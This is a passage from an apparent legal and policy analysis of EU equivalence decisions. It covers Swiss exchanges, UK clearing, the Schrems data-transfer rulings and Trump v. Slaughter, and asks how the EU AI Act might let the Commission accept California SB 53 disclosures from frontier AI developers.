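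In June the Swiss government asked for further assurances on state subsidies, wage protection and the free movement of EU citizens. Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker offered clarifications but refused to renegotiate, according to Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019). The Swiss parliament then told its government to seek changes anyway, and the Commission let recognition lapse.

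None of the three disputed subjects concerned how stock exchanges are run, and no change in Swiss exchange rules could explain the decision. The expiry date made it easier to end recognition, because the Commission did not have to find fault with Swiss rules or adopt a new act. If the EU put an expiry date on its acceptance of American AI disclosures, it could likewise let that acceptance lapse in a dispute over digital taxes or tariffs.

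### Switzerland's counter-measure and where the trading went

Switzerland had prepared a response by adopting a rule on November 30, 2018, that required foreign venues to get Swiss recognition before trading certain Swiss shares, as the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council brings measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure into force* (2018) announced. The rule would affect EU venues only if the EU stopped recognizing Swiss exchanges. The Federal Department of Finance activated it against EU venues from July 1, 2019, according to its *FDF activates protective measure to protect stock exchange infrastructure* (2019).

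The rule kept Swiss exchanges open to European investors, as well as retaliating against the EU. The EU requirement covered Swiss shares only because they traded on EU venues. Once Switzerland banned that trading, the requirement no longer applied, so EU firms could keep buying and selling the shares in Zurich.

EU-based platforms had historically handled about 30% of trading in Swiss shares, according to *The only game in town* (McDowell, 2020), and they dropped more than 300 stocks. The main Swiss exchange, SIX, increased its share of average daily turnover from 37% in June to 50.9% in July and 52.7% in September. Most of the rest took place off exchanges, either through private deals or with firms that trade from their own books. SIX's president later said that its share had risen from 70% to nearly 100% (SWI swissinfo.ch, *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president*),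 but those figures must leave out off-exchange trades.

The monthly totals overstate the increase in trading because July had 23 trading days and June had 19, according to the full release in Mondo Visione's *SIX Trading Key Figures* (2019). SIX (2019) announced that July's turnover was CHF 138.1 billion, 26% more than in June, and that the number of trades had risen by 71.4%. Turnover per day rose by about 4%, or about 11% for shares and funds alone.

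It is less clear whether investors paid more. Virtu Financial, a high-speed trading firm, reported that small and mid-sized Swiss stocks had become around 20% more expensive to trade. But according to the Swiss exchange, the gap between buying and selling prices for those stocks narrowed from 0.204% to 0.189% between June and September. Some fund managers told McDowell that they preferred having all trading in one place. Reuss (2020), in *Finding a New Balance*, found no fall in total turnover, but he ran the exchange that had gained the business.

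So the EU's decision seems to have done little immediate damage to its target and took business away from European platforms. It did inconvenience Swiss companies, which could no longer list their shares in the EU as well as at home, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, although Bruegel says that existing cross-listed shares remained tradable in both places. *EU row with Bern* (Mason, 2019) reports that SIX's chief executive warned that the dispute might eventually hurt investment in Swiss markets. The decision did not produce the treaty either, since Switzerland abandoned the negotiations in May 2021.

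California could not protect its developers in the same way. Switzerland could take its companies' shares off European platforms and still offer investors a market in Zurich. If the EU stopped recognising Californian documents, an AI developer would have to write the European ones or leave the European market.

The dispute with the EU faded without the Commission recognising the Swiss exchanges again. A reform that took effect in March 2024 limited the EU's trading requirement to shares with identification numbers from the European Economic Area, which leaves out most Swiss shares. ESMA had already been applying this distinction in practice. Switzerland moved its counter-measure into ordinary law in January 2024 and stopped applying it to the EU from May 1, 2025. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list* (2025) says that the Council still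 wants equivalence. Britain had settled its side much earlier. The State Secretariat for International Finance's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025) records that British recognition of the Swiss exchanges took effect on February 3, 2021, weeks after EU rules stopped applying in Britain, and that Switzerland let London platforms resume trading that day.

### Britain after Brexit

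Traders in London followed the Swiss dispute closely. *As bourse battle rumbles on, Swiss stock exchange scores early win* (Reuters, in Business Recorder, 2019) described it as a test case for how London might trade EU shares after Brexit.

The United Kingdom's rules should have been easy to assess for equivalence. The country had copied EU financial law into its own, so the two rulebooks were nearly identical when EU rules stopped applying there at the end of 2020. British regulators had also spent decades applying the European rules. Yet the Commission adopted only temporary decisions on clearing houses and securities depositories, while Britain granted the EU a much wider set of equivalence decisions in November 2020.

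The Commission had sent the British government questionnaires covering 28 areas. In December 2020 it said it could not finish its assessments until it knew more about how Britain would diverge from EU rules, how British regulators would use their discretion over European firms, and how Britain's temporary arrangements would affect those firms.

The concern about divergence was reasonable, since British ministers had presented the freedom to change the rules as a benefit of leaving the EU. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses EU's Approach to Financial Services Equivalence Decisions* (2017) had also predicted that Britain would very likely count as a high-impact country. But every recognised country can change its laws, and the Commission has the power to monitor changes and withdraw recognition. It could have recognised the existing British rules and required notice of changes,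 much as the CFTC did with European ones. Instead, it asked about future law, which made recognition depend on something no government can fully promise. Similarly, California's governor could not guarantee what the legislature will do to SB 53 next year.

Clearing houses got different treatment because European firms could not manage without the British ones. In September 2020, the Commission recognised the British clearing houses until June 30, 2022, to give firms time to move their business to the EU. A working group that included the European Central Bank then studied the move. The Commission later extended recognition to June 2025 because the EU needed more time to build enough clearing capacity (European Commission, 2025).

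In January 2025 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* again recognised the British rules, this time until June 30, 2028. The official announcement, in EU Reporter's *Commission extends time-limited equivalence for UK central counterparties*, says the extension allows time for a reform meant to make European clearing more attractive and reduce the EU's "overreliance" on British clearing houses. ESMA then extended its own recognition of ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear to the same date, according to FX News Group's *ESMA extends tiering and recognition of three UK-based CCPs*.

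These deadlines reflect the EU's dependence on London more than any defect in British rules. They have become less convincing with each extension, because the Commission would hurt European banks if it let recognition lapse before they had an alternative to London. A host can credibly threaten to end recognition only if it can manage without that recognition. The AI Office could manage fairly easily if its own staff could still read and check a full European filing, but it would lose that ability if it let American authorities do the work for several years.

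### Five repeals over credit ratings

On July 29, 2019, four weeks after the Swiss lapse, the Commission ended recognition for five other countries, with much less controversy. The decisions concerned credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The EU had tightened its rules for these agencies in 2013, so the Commission had to check whether the rules in nine countries it had recognised were still equivalent.

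The Commission renewed its decisions for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States and repealed those for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. It said it had never repealed existing decisions before. The five countries had not relaxed their rules, but had decided that too little business depended on recognition to justify changing their laws to match the new European standard.

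The Commission told the governments what it intended to do, gave them a chance to respond and published the drafts for comment. They knew which standard they had failed to meet and could have kept recognition by adopting it. Switzerland could not have kept recognition by changing its stock-exchange rules, because the Commission already considered them good enough.

AI recognition would probably often end this way, even with goodwill on both sides. The EU is likely to revise its Code of Practice as models and testing methods change, so a Californian framework that satisfied the first version might not satisfy a revised one. California would then face Canada's choice, and might reasonably decline to amend a statute for the convenience of a few companies. A recognition decision would be less likely to end whenever one side updated its rules if it let companies fill such gaps themselves, as American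 clearing houses did over margin.

### Is the discretion necessary?

The Commission defends its freedom to grant and withdraw equivalence as a form of risk management. Because the EU and its partners have no common court, withdrawal is one of the few remedies the Commission has if a partner's supervision deteriorates. Requiring it to recognise every country that met a written list of criteria would also favour countries with good laws but weak enforcement, the problem Verdier identified.

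In a staff paper, the European Commission (2017) called the prospect of equivalence one of the major incentives for foreign regulators to cooperate and bring their rules closer to the EU's. The Commission can offer this incentive only if it can also withhold equivalence.

But the incentive also depends on countries believing that the EU will reward them for meeting its standards, and Switzerland lost recognition even though it met them. Firms also learn to doubt that recognition will last. The main saving from recognition comes from dismantling a second compliance system, and a company that might need that system again in six months will be reluctant to dismantle it. An AI developer might keep writing a full Model Report for the EU even if the AI Office accepted its American documents, because the staff who know how to write one would be hard to replace at short notice.

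The critics have the better case about Switzerland. The need to protect investors justifies a broad power to withdraw recognition when rules, supervision or cooperation get worse, or when the EU raises its own standards. It does not explain why a disagreement about wages made Swiss exchanges unsuitable for European investors. The Commission could fairly answer that access to its market is a legitimate bargaining tool and that it had announced the condition 18 months earlier, but that is an argument about trade policy. A regulator that uses recognition this way should expect others to treat its technical findings as negotiable too.

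In the British case, the financial stability concerns were real for clearing houses, but they are a less persuasive explanation for why the Commission adopted so few other decisions.

### Proposals for notice and review

In a July 2018 white paper on its future relationship with the EU, the British government proposed limiting each side's discretion over equivalence. Each would still make its own decisions, but they would agree on common methods of assessment and consult before withdrawing a decision. They would also give notice in proportion to the size of the change and protect rights that firms had already acquired. The EU did not want to share control over its decisions. In their political declaration of October 2019, the two sides promised only transparency and appropriate consultation.

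In its 2019 paper, the Commission offered more modest improvements, mainly public drafts and closer monitoring. It argued that good monitoring should make withdrawal less likely, because officials would notice differences early enough to deal with them. This is sensible for the gradual changes that caused the credit-rating repeals, but monitoring would not have helped Switzerland. Deslandes, Dias and Magnus (2019) pointed out in *Third country equivalence in EU banking and financial regulation* that the Commission's paper outlined a stronger regime for high-impact countries. The Bankenverband, the association of German private banks, observed that the Commission planned no overall reform and left decisions unilateral and discretionary.

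Britain and Switzerland have since chosen a more cooperative design. Their Berne Financial Services Agreement rests on mutual recognition and has a joint committee that reviews how it is working. EconoTimes' *UK and Switzerland Review Berne Financial Services Agreement at First Meeting* (2026) reports that at its first meeting the committee examined how firms had used the agreement and heard from regulators. A joint committee cannot stop a determined government from leaving, but it lets both sides raise a problem before either acts on it.

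An EU decision on American AI documents could include similar protections without giving up the Commission's right to withdraw. It could limit the grounds for withdrawal to matters such as the content of disclosures, the quality of supervision and cooperation between authorities. Six months' notice, the period in the 1998 agreement on product testing, would give developers time to prepare European documents. For models already on the market, the AI Office could keep accepting existing American documents until the developer's next scheduled update. But if an American document turned out to conceal a serious danger, the AI Office should be able to stop relying on it immediately, as EASA did with the 737 MAX.

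## How courts ended two transatlantic data-transfer agreements

The Commission chose to let Swiss recognition lapse, but it has tried hard to keep recognizing American data protection. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, still struck down one adequacy decision in 2015 and its replacement in 2020. Both cases grew out of a complaint by one Facebook user, an Austrian named Max Schrems.

### A promise that the FTC can enforce

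EU law restricts sending personal data outside the EU, because companies could otherwise avoid European privacy rules by moving the data abroad. Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) calls an adequacy decision by far the simplest and broadest basis for transfers. The main alternative is a contract with standard clauses that the Commission has approved.

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so the Commission could not easily declare the whole country adequate. The two governments built a voluntary scheme for companies instead. Suppose a German firm wants a company in Texas to run its payroll. The Texan company certifies to the US Commerce Department that it follows privacy principles, which limit how it may use the data and let people see what it holds about them. It publishes this promise and renews the certification every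 year. If it breaks the promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can take action against it for deception. The Commission's adequacy decision covers only companies on the Commerce Department's list.

More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the current scheme in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Few complaints reach the FTC, because the company must respond first and complaints then go to an independent dispute body and binding arbitration. Many of the FTC's own cases have concerned certification. In January 2014 it settled with 12 companies, including three American football teams, that had claimed to be certified after letting their certification lapse.

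SB 53 resembles self-certification, since it makes a large AI developer follow a framework it wrote itself. Encouragingly, neither judgment against the data schemes rejected self-certification. In 2015 the Court of Justice said that a country could use it if effective supervision caught and punished companies that broke their promises. The court struck down both schemes because of what American intelligence agencies could do with the data.

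### Safe Harbor and the first Schrems judgment

The Commission approved the first scheme, Safe Harbor, in 2000. Companies could set its principles aside when American national security, public interest or law enforcement required it. The Commission's decision did not examine what limits American law placed on government agencies in those cases.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting data from large American internet companies. Schrems complained to the Irish data protection commissioner, who supervised Facebook's European business. He argued that American law did not protect his data from the agency. The commissioner declined to investigate, partly because the Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. Schrems went to the Irish High Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's finding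 bound the commissioner.

The Court of Justice ruled on October 6, 2015, that a national authority must examine such a complaint even when an adequacy decision exists, although only the Court can declare that decision invalid. It then declared the decision in this case invalid. The law at the time required "adequate" protection, and the judges read this in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to mean protection "essentially equivalent" to what people have in the EU. A foreign country may use different methods as long as they work in practice.

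This is an outcomes-based test, like those American financial regulators use. But the CFTC could decide how much difference to tolerate between two sets of swap rules, while the Commission cannot negotiate away the minimum set by the Charter. The court also said that the rights at stake required strict review of the Commission's assessment.

The court struck down Safe Harbor because the Commission had never found that American law limited the agencies' access to the data or gave Europeans a remedy against it. The court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. It also said that denying people any legal way to see, correct or erase their data compromises the essence of their right to judicial protection.

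### Privacy Shield and the second Schrems judgment

The Commission adopted a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016. The United States gave written assurances about the limits on its surveillance, relying heavily on President Obama's 2014 directive extending some privacy protections to foreigners. A State Department official, the Ombudsperson, would handle Europeans' complaints about US intelligence agencies, and the two sides would review the scheme every year.

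Schrems had meanwhile revised his complaint, because Facebook said it was sending much of its data under standard contract clauses. The case went back to the Court of Justice, which also examined Privacy Shield. On July 16, 2020, the court applied the same test of essential equivalence and found that American surveillance programmes were not limited to what was strictly necessary. It found Obama's directive insufficient because it gave people no rights they could enforce against the American authorities in court.

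The court did not regard the Ombudsperson as a substitute for a tribunal, because the official reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal and could not make decisions that bound the intelligence agencies.

American critics have complained of a double standard, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, whose own agencies also collect data on a large scale. They have a point about how governments behave, but the EU's Court of Justice did not hold only the United States to demanding rules. Three months after the second Schrems judgment, it restricted the bulk retention of communications data in France and Belgium.

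Privacy Shield ended on the day of the judgment, with no transition period for the more than 5,000 companies using it. The court left the standard clauses in place but told companies to check whether American law allowed the recipient to honour them. Facebook's parent company, Meta, kept using the clauses, and in May 2023 the Irish authority fined it €1.2 billion for those transfers. When a court ends recognition, companies may get no time to adjust, and their fallback may also be illegal.

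### The Data Privacy Framework and the Latombe case

President Biden responded to the second ruling with an executive order in October 2022. It limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate for a list of objectives and gave Europeans a new way to complain. An intelligence official would review each complaint first, and the complainant could then appeal to a new Data Protection Review Court, whose decisions would bind the agencies. The court is part of the executive branch, not the judiciary. In July 2023, the Commission adopted the third adequacy decision, for the Data Privacy Framework, against the European Parliament's non-binding advice.

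Philippe Latombe, a member of the French National Assembly, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

The General Court dismissed the whole case on September 3, 2025. It accepted that the review court was independent enough, noting that its judges could lose their posts only for cause and that the agencies could not improperly influence their work. It also accepted that an executive order, rather than a law passed by Congress, could provide the necessary legal basis. The General Court held that bulk collection needed judicial review afterwards but not authorisation beforehand, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* explains.

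The ruling confirmed only that the United States offered adequate protection when the Commission adopted its decision, as King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) points out. EU Law Analysis (2025) criticises this choice of date as a departure from the Court of Justice's earlier practice of considering the situation at the time of the challenge. The date mattered because a new president took office in January 2025 and began dismissing some of the officials on whom the Commission had relied.

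Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025. The official notice, EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025), lists Ireland and the United States as parties alongside the Commission. As of November 2026, the Court had not yet ruled.

Latombe may lose without a ruling on his objections. Theodore Christakis, a law professor quoted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects the Court of Justice to find that Latombe had no right to sue, because the decision affects him no differently from millions of other people. The General Court skipped this question and ruled on the merits. If Christakis is right, the framework would stay in force, but someone else could raise the same objections by complaining to a national authority, as Schrems did.

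### Dismissing the supervisors

In its 2023 decision, the European Commission relied on the FTC to supervise companies and on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to oversee the intelligence agencies. Congress created the board after the September 11 attacks. The Commission also expected the board to review each year whether the new complaint system was working.

In January 2025 the White House asked the board's Democratic members to resign, and dismissed them when they did not. One Republican remained, too few for the board to make formal decisions. Two of the former members sued, and JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports that they won in May. But the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that ruling. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a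 similar case about the FTC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The appeal was apparently still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the board's former members.

The FTC case began in March 2025, when Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. By law, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump gave no such reason and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

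On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates businesses and sues on behalf of the United States. The Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners.

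The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception. On the same day, the court upheld its governors' protection against at-will removal, citing the bank's distinct history. The justices did not settle other questions, including the position of specialised courts outside the ordinary judiciary.

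### What remains of the Commission's reasoning

The Commission's 2023 decision had described the FTC commissioners' protection against dismissal. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a letter of July 31, the EDPB, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, asked the Commission to assess whether the ruling affected the framework. In a statement titled *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, counted 259 places where the decision relies on the FTC and called for an orderly withdrawal.

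Officials on both sides disagree. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, told a conference in November 2026 that the FTC could still enforce companies' commitments and was obliged to. Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the assessment was continuing, but that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access to data. Duball reports that Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not filed it.

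Companies' duties and the FTC's powers are unchanged, as the officials say, but under EU law it also matters whether a politician could influence how an authority uses its powers. In an earlier case about Germany, the Court of Justice required data protection authorities to be free from government influence even when they supervised only private companies. That rule applies directly only within the EU. For foreign countries, the General Data Protection Regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an independent authority exists and works effectively. Verfassungsblog treats independence as a precondition for adequacy. The Court of Justice could instead weigh it as one factor alongside arbitration and the American courts, but a commission whose members the president can dismiss at will is a weak basis for finding essential equivalence.

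It is less clear that the ruling undermines the Data Protection Review Court. An opinion article, IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, rejects the claim that if the FTC loses its independence, the court does too. One good reason to distinguish them is that Congress restricted the dismissal of FTC commissioners, while the executive branch bound itself to the limits that protect the court's judges. Verfassungsblog suggests that a president could restore the FTC's independence in the same way, at least for European data.

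But a president can also revoke an executive order, as noyb stresses. Before the Slaughter ruling, the EU could hope that Congress would one day put such protections into a statute. Congress probably can no longer do that for agencies that enforce the law against private parties. Congress could still require a quorum, or votes from members of both parties, before an agency acts, though the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow or prevent agency action.

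The EU and American constitutions now conflict over independent oversight. Schrems argues that the EU could drop its demand for such oversight only by changing its treaties, which requires every member state to agree. American negotiators can offer presidential promises, but not commissioners whom the president cannot dismiss.

### Would the same thing happen to AI disclosure?

The Commission decisions struck down in the Schrems cases were vulnerable because they affected a right that individuals could enforce in court and relied on commitments by the US executive that a later administration could change. Mutual recognition of AI disclosure rules would share both weaknesses to some degree.

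If the AI Office accepted the San Francisco company's Californian framework, no personal data would move to a country whose agencies might read it. The Charter's requirement of independent supervision applies to personal data, not to AI safety in general. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the EU could hardly insist that American supervisors be more independent than its own.

However, the AI Act also aims to protect the rights in the Charter, and it covers some risks that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. A challenger could argue that by accepting a Californian document, the Commission had excused developers from assessing dangers to Europeans' rights. This argument would be strong if the Commission accepted the document without conditions, but much weaker if developers still had to send the AI Office a supplement on the missing risks. Courts would probably also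 give the Commission more latitude than in the Schrems cases, because comparing methods of testing AI models is a technical judgement and no Charter right clearly guarantees a particular method.

Some American commitments on AI would be easier to withdraw than others. Trump's power to dismiss federal commissioners does not extend to the state officials who enforce SB 53, and California's voters elect their attorney general separately from the governor. The legislature could weaken the statute, but it would have to do so in public. CAISI's voluntary testing would be easier to withdraw, because the executive branch can change its priorities quickly. If the Commission relied on that testing, it should specify in its decision that recognition ends for any model CAISI stops testing. The second Schrems judgment also suggests giving enforceable duties more weight than letters of assurance.

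### Who could sue

Any member state, the European Parliament or the Council could ask the EU courts to annul a formal recognition decision. They would not have to show that the decision affected them, but would normally have to bring the case within two months.

Private parties face a much harder test. If a decision is not addressed to them, they must usually show that it concerns them directly and individually. Under the *Plaumann* case of 1963, a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. For some general decisions, direct concern is enough. An ordinary user of an AI model would probably fail either test, because accepting a different safety report changes the developer's duties, not the user's legal position. Christakis makes a similar argument about Latombe, although the data framework at least permits companies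 to do something with people's data.

A European competitor would have a better chance. In a 2018 case about Italian property tax, the Court of Justice let a private school challenge a Commission decision that left competing church-run schools with a tax advantage. A French AI developer that still had to write a full Model Report could argue that its American rivals were getting a similar advantage. Its case would be weak if the decision also let the French company use documents it had written for California.

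Schrems avoided these limits by starting with a complaint to a national authority, which European data protection law entitles everyone to make. That route is mostly unavailable for general-purpose AI, because the AI Office supervises the models and the AI Act gives the right to complain about them to companies that build products on them. Someone harmed by a model might still get the recognition decision before the Court of Justice by suing the developer for damages in a national court. If the developer relied on the decision in its defence, the judge could ask the Court of Justice whether it was valid. This could happen years after developers had stopped preparing full European documents.

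The AI Office could also start accepting American documents without a formal decision. Opponents would then struggle to identify an act for a court to annul, but developers would have no decision to rely on if the AI Office changed its mind.

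## Legal routes in the EU AI Act for recognising US disclosures

The AI Act contains no clause that lets the European Commission declare another country's rules for frontier models equivalent to the EU's. EU financial laws and the GDPR contain comparable clauses. Without one, the Commission cannot adopt a decision recognising California's SB 53 like the one it adopted for the Swiss stock exchanges.

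Although the EU amended the Act in July 2026, nothing in Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, lets compliance with foreign law count as compliance with the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the Act's text. Mentions of equivalence in other chapters are mostly about equivalence between EU laws. Under Article 73(9), for example, providers of certain high-risk systems can report fewer kinds of incident if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them.

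The Commission can use US documents, standards and test results under the current Act, but it must judge them against EU duties.

### Codes and standards

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow the provider of a general-purpose model to show compliance by following a code of practice or a European harmonised standard, or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

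Article 56(1) requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps to draw up a code of practice, so a code can reflect American practice. The AI Office could bring the Code's structure and definitions closer to SB 53's, so that a developer could write one framework for both. But Article 56(2) also requires it to aim for codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so it should not drop a European duty merely because California has no counterpart.

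*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, currently leaves some room for foreign material. Under recital (d) of its safety chapter, companies may be able to rely on international standards that cover the Code's provisions. Under recital (f), companies' methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently merit "consideration for wider adoption". This resembles an outcomes-based test, but the recital is about new safety techniques, and "consideration" falls well short of a finding that the company has complied.

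A less prominent provision may save developers more work. Signatories to the Code must do a full risk assessment before releasing a model, but they need not repeat parts of its earlier assessments that are still appropriate. The Code does not limit this to assessments written for European authorities, so the San Francisco company can test once whether its model helps people make biological weapons and use the results in both its Californian and European documents.

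Even a company that follows the whole Code gets limited legal protection. According to Samwald and colleagues, one of the Code's objectives is to help companies demonstrate compliance, but adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A Californian document that the AI Office accepted under the Code is very unlikely to have a stronger legal effect.

The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", which might have helped with recognising US disclosures. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states, and publishes the result. According to Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation, formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and do not create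 a presumption of conformity. The change makes the Code easier to revise, but the Commission can no longer give a recognition clause in it the force of a formal act.

Under Article 40, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model that conforms to a harmonised standard referenced in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. European standards bodies could adopt an international standard for managing frontier risks, and American developers could use the same standard at home. This would resemble the SEC's acceptance of international accounting standards.

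Standards are slow to write, however. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards for those systems were late. Methods of testing frontier models change quickly, so a standard for them could be out of date by the time the Commission referenced it.

### Offering a Californian framework to the AI Office

A developer can offer its own means of compliance instead of following the Code, but most of the large American developers have given up that option by signing. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. A developer could presumably also sign only the transparency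 and copyright chapters and offer its Californian framework in place of the safety chapter.

BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that companies that do not follow the Code must demonstrate how they comply and tell the AI Office what measures they have taken. Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code (European Commission, 2025).

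The company would have to address each of its duties under Article 55, including the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". A Californian framework mostly describes procedures, so it would help most with risk management and security. It could not show that the company had properly evaluated this particular model, so the company would also need to attach test results, probably in more detail than in the transparency report it publishes in California.

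The gap analysis would also identify missing forecasts. For each risk that it sorts into tiers, a signatory of the Code estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. SB 53 does not require these estimates. The company could reasonably argue that frequent testing serves the same purpose, because it would reveal a dangerous capability in time to respond, but adding a page of estimates would probably be easier than arguing the point.

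Redactions would cause a similar problem. A signatory gives the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but California lets companies redact the version they publish. The AI Office could not judge whether measures were adequate if it could not read them, so the company would have to send the full text, which Article 78 would protect.

The Commission would then assess the filing, but the Act sets no deadline and no detailed test of what counts as adequate. The company would not need approval before releasing its model and would not receive a certificate afterwards. The AI Office might ask for more information, say nothing, or conclude months later that the company's measures had been inadequate. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), companies outside the Code may also face more requests than signatories, for whom the Commission will focus on monitoring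 adherence to the Code.

The company would also have to persuade its EU representative. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who verifies that the provider has met its duties and keeps the technical documentation available for ten years. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. A cautious representative might therefore insist on a full European framework, even if the AI Office would have accepted the Californian one.

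Under this route, the Commission would accept a company's document without recognising the US law behind it. SB 53 would still help the company, because it makes the framework legally binding and therefore more believable than a voluntary promise. But the Commission would be assessing only that company's measures, so a second Californian developer would have to justify its own.

This route would also save only a modest amount of work, because writing a gap analysis requires the company to go through the Code measure by measure, which is much of the effort it hoped to avoid. The route is more promising for companies that already have a good Californian framework and object to particular commitments in the Code. Some may try it soon, because providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of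 Practice*, 2025).

### American laboratories and European certificates

Article 39 is the only part of the Act that provides for accepting the work of foreign assessors. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, the EU can authorise an assessment body from a country with which it has an agreement, if the body meets the Act's requirements for European bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". The European Commission's *Recital 127* adds that the Commission should actively explore international instruments for this purpose and pursue mutual recognition agreements.

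These provisions follow the model of the 1998 agreement on product testing and cover only some high-risk systems. Providers of most systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or education, check their own compliance. Foreign assessors would therefore matter mainly for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and for some biometric systems.

Chapter V does not require a certificate from an outside body, so an American laboratory has none to issue for a frontier model. A developer can still commission a test from an American laboratory and send the results to the AI Office. Article 55 requires evaluations to use standardised protocols and reflect the state of the art, but it does not restrict where they take place or the nationality of the people who run them. There is no duty to accept the results for models, which an agreement of the kind described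 in Article 39 would add.

### An equivalence test inside EU law

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the Commission the power to decide that other rules are good enough for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. For example, a company selling a medical scanner that uses AI to detect tumours must manage the scanner's risks under medical device law, and the AI Act would also require it to manage the risks of the AI.

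Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific duties in the AI Act where a listed EU product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also find that the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must adopt the first delegated acts by August 2, 2027, naming the systems and duties concerned and setting the conditions. Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to each act, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt them.

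The test combines two methods that US financial regulators have used separately. The Commission must compare individual duties, as the CFTC does, and can relax one while keeping another. It must also assess the overall result, as the SEC does, so it could not relax several duties that each seemed redundant if relaxing them all would leave a gap.

The power does not cover American law. The equivalent protection must come from EU product legislation, and the Commission may limit only the duties on high-risk systems, not those in Articles 53 and 55. A future legislature could copy the wording for foreign frontier AI laws, but it would have to add a good deal, because the current wording compares EU laws, which the same legislature controls and the Court of Justice can interpret. To rely on SB 53, the Commission would also need to examine how well California enforces the statute, arrange to receive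 information from the state, and be able to withdraw recognition if the law changed.

The Omnibus weakens the objection to recognition that equivalence has no place in a law that protects fundamental rights. Parliament and the Council have now accepted that another law can protect those rights well enough for the Commission to disapply parts of the AI Act, though a foreign law would still be harder to accept.

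### Guidance, a treaty or an amendment

The Commission could go further most quickly by issuing guidance on American documents. It could state which parts of a Californian framework the AI Office will normally accept, and publish a standard supplement for the rest. The San Francisco company would then write one main document and a short European annex, much as a Canadian company adds American disclosures to its home prospectus. A revised Code could offer the same option to signatories.

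Guidance would give companies some certainty, because the EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines or give good reasons for departing from them. But guidance cannot waive a duty that the Act imposes. For example, the Commission could not use it to excuse developers from assessing large-scale manipulation on the grounds that SB 53 doesn't mention it. The Court of Justice could also read the Act differently from the Commission.

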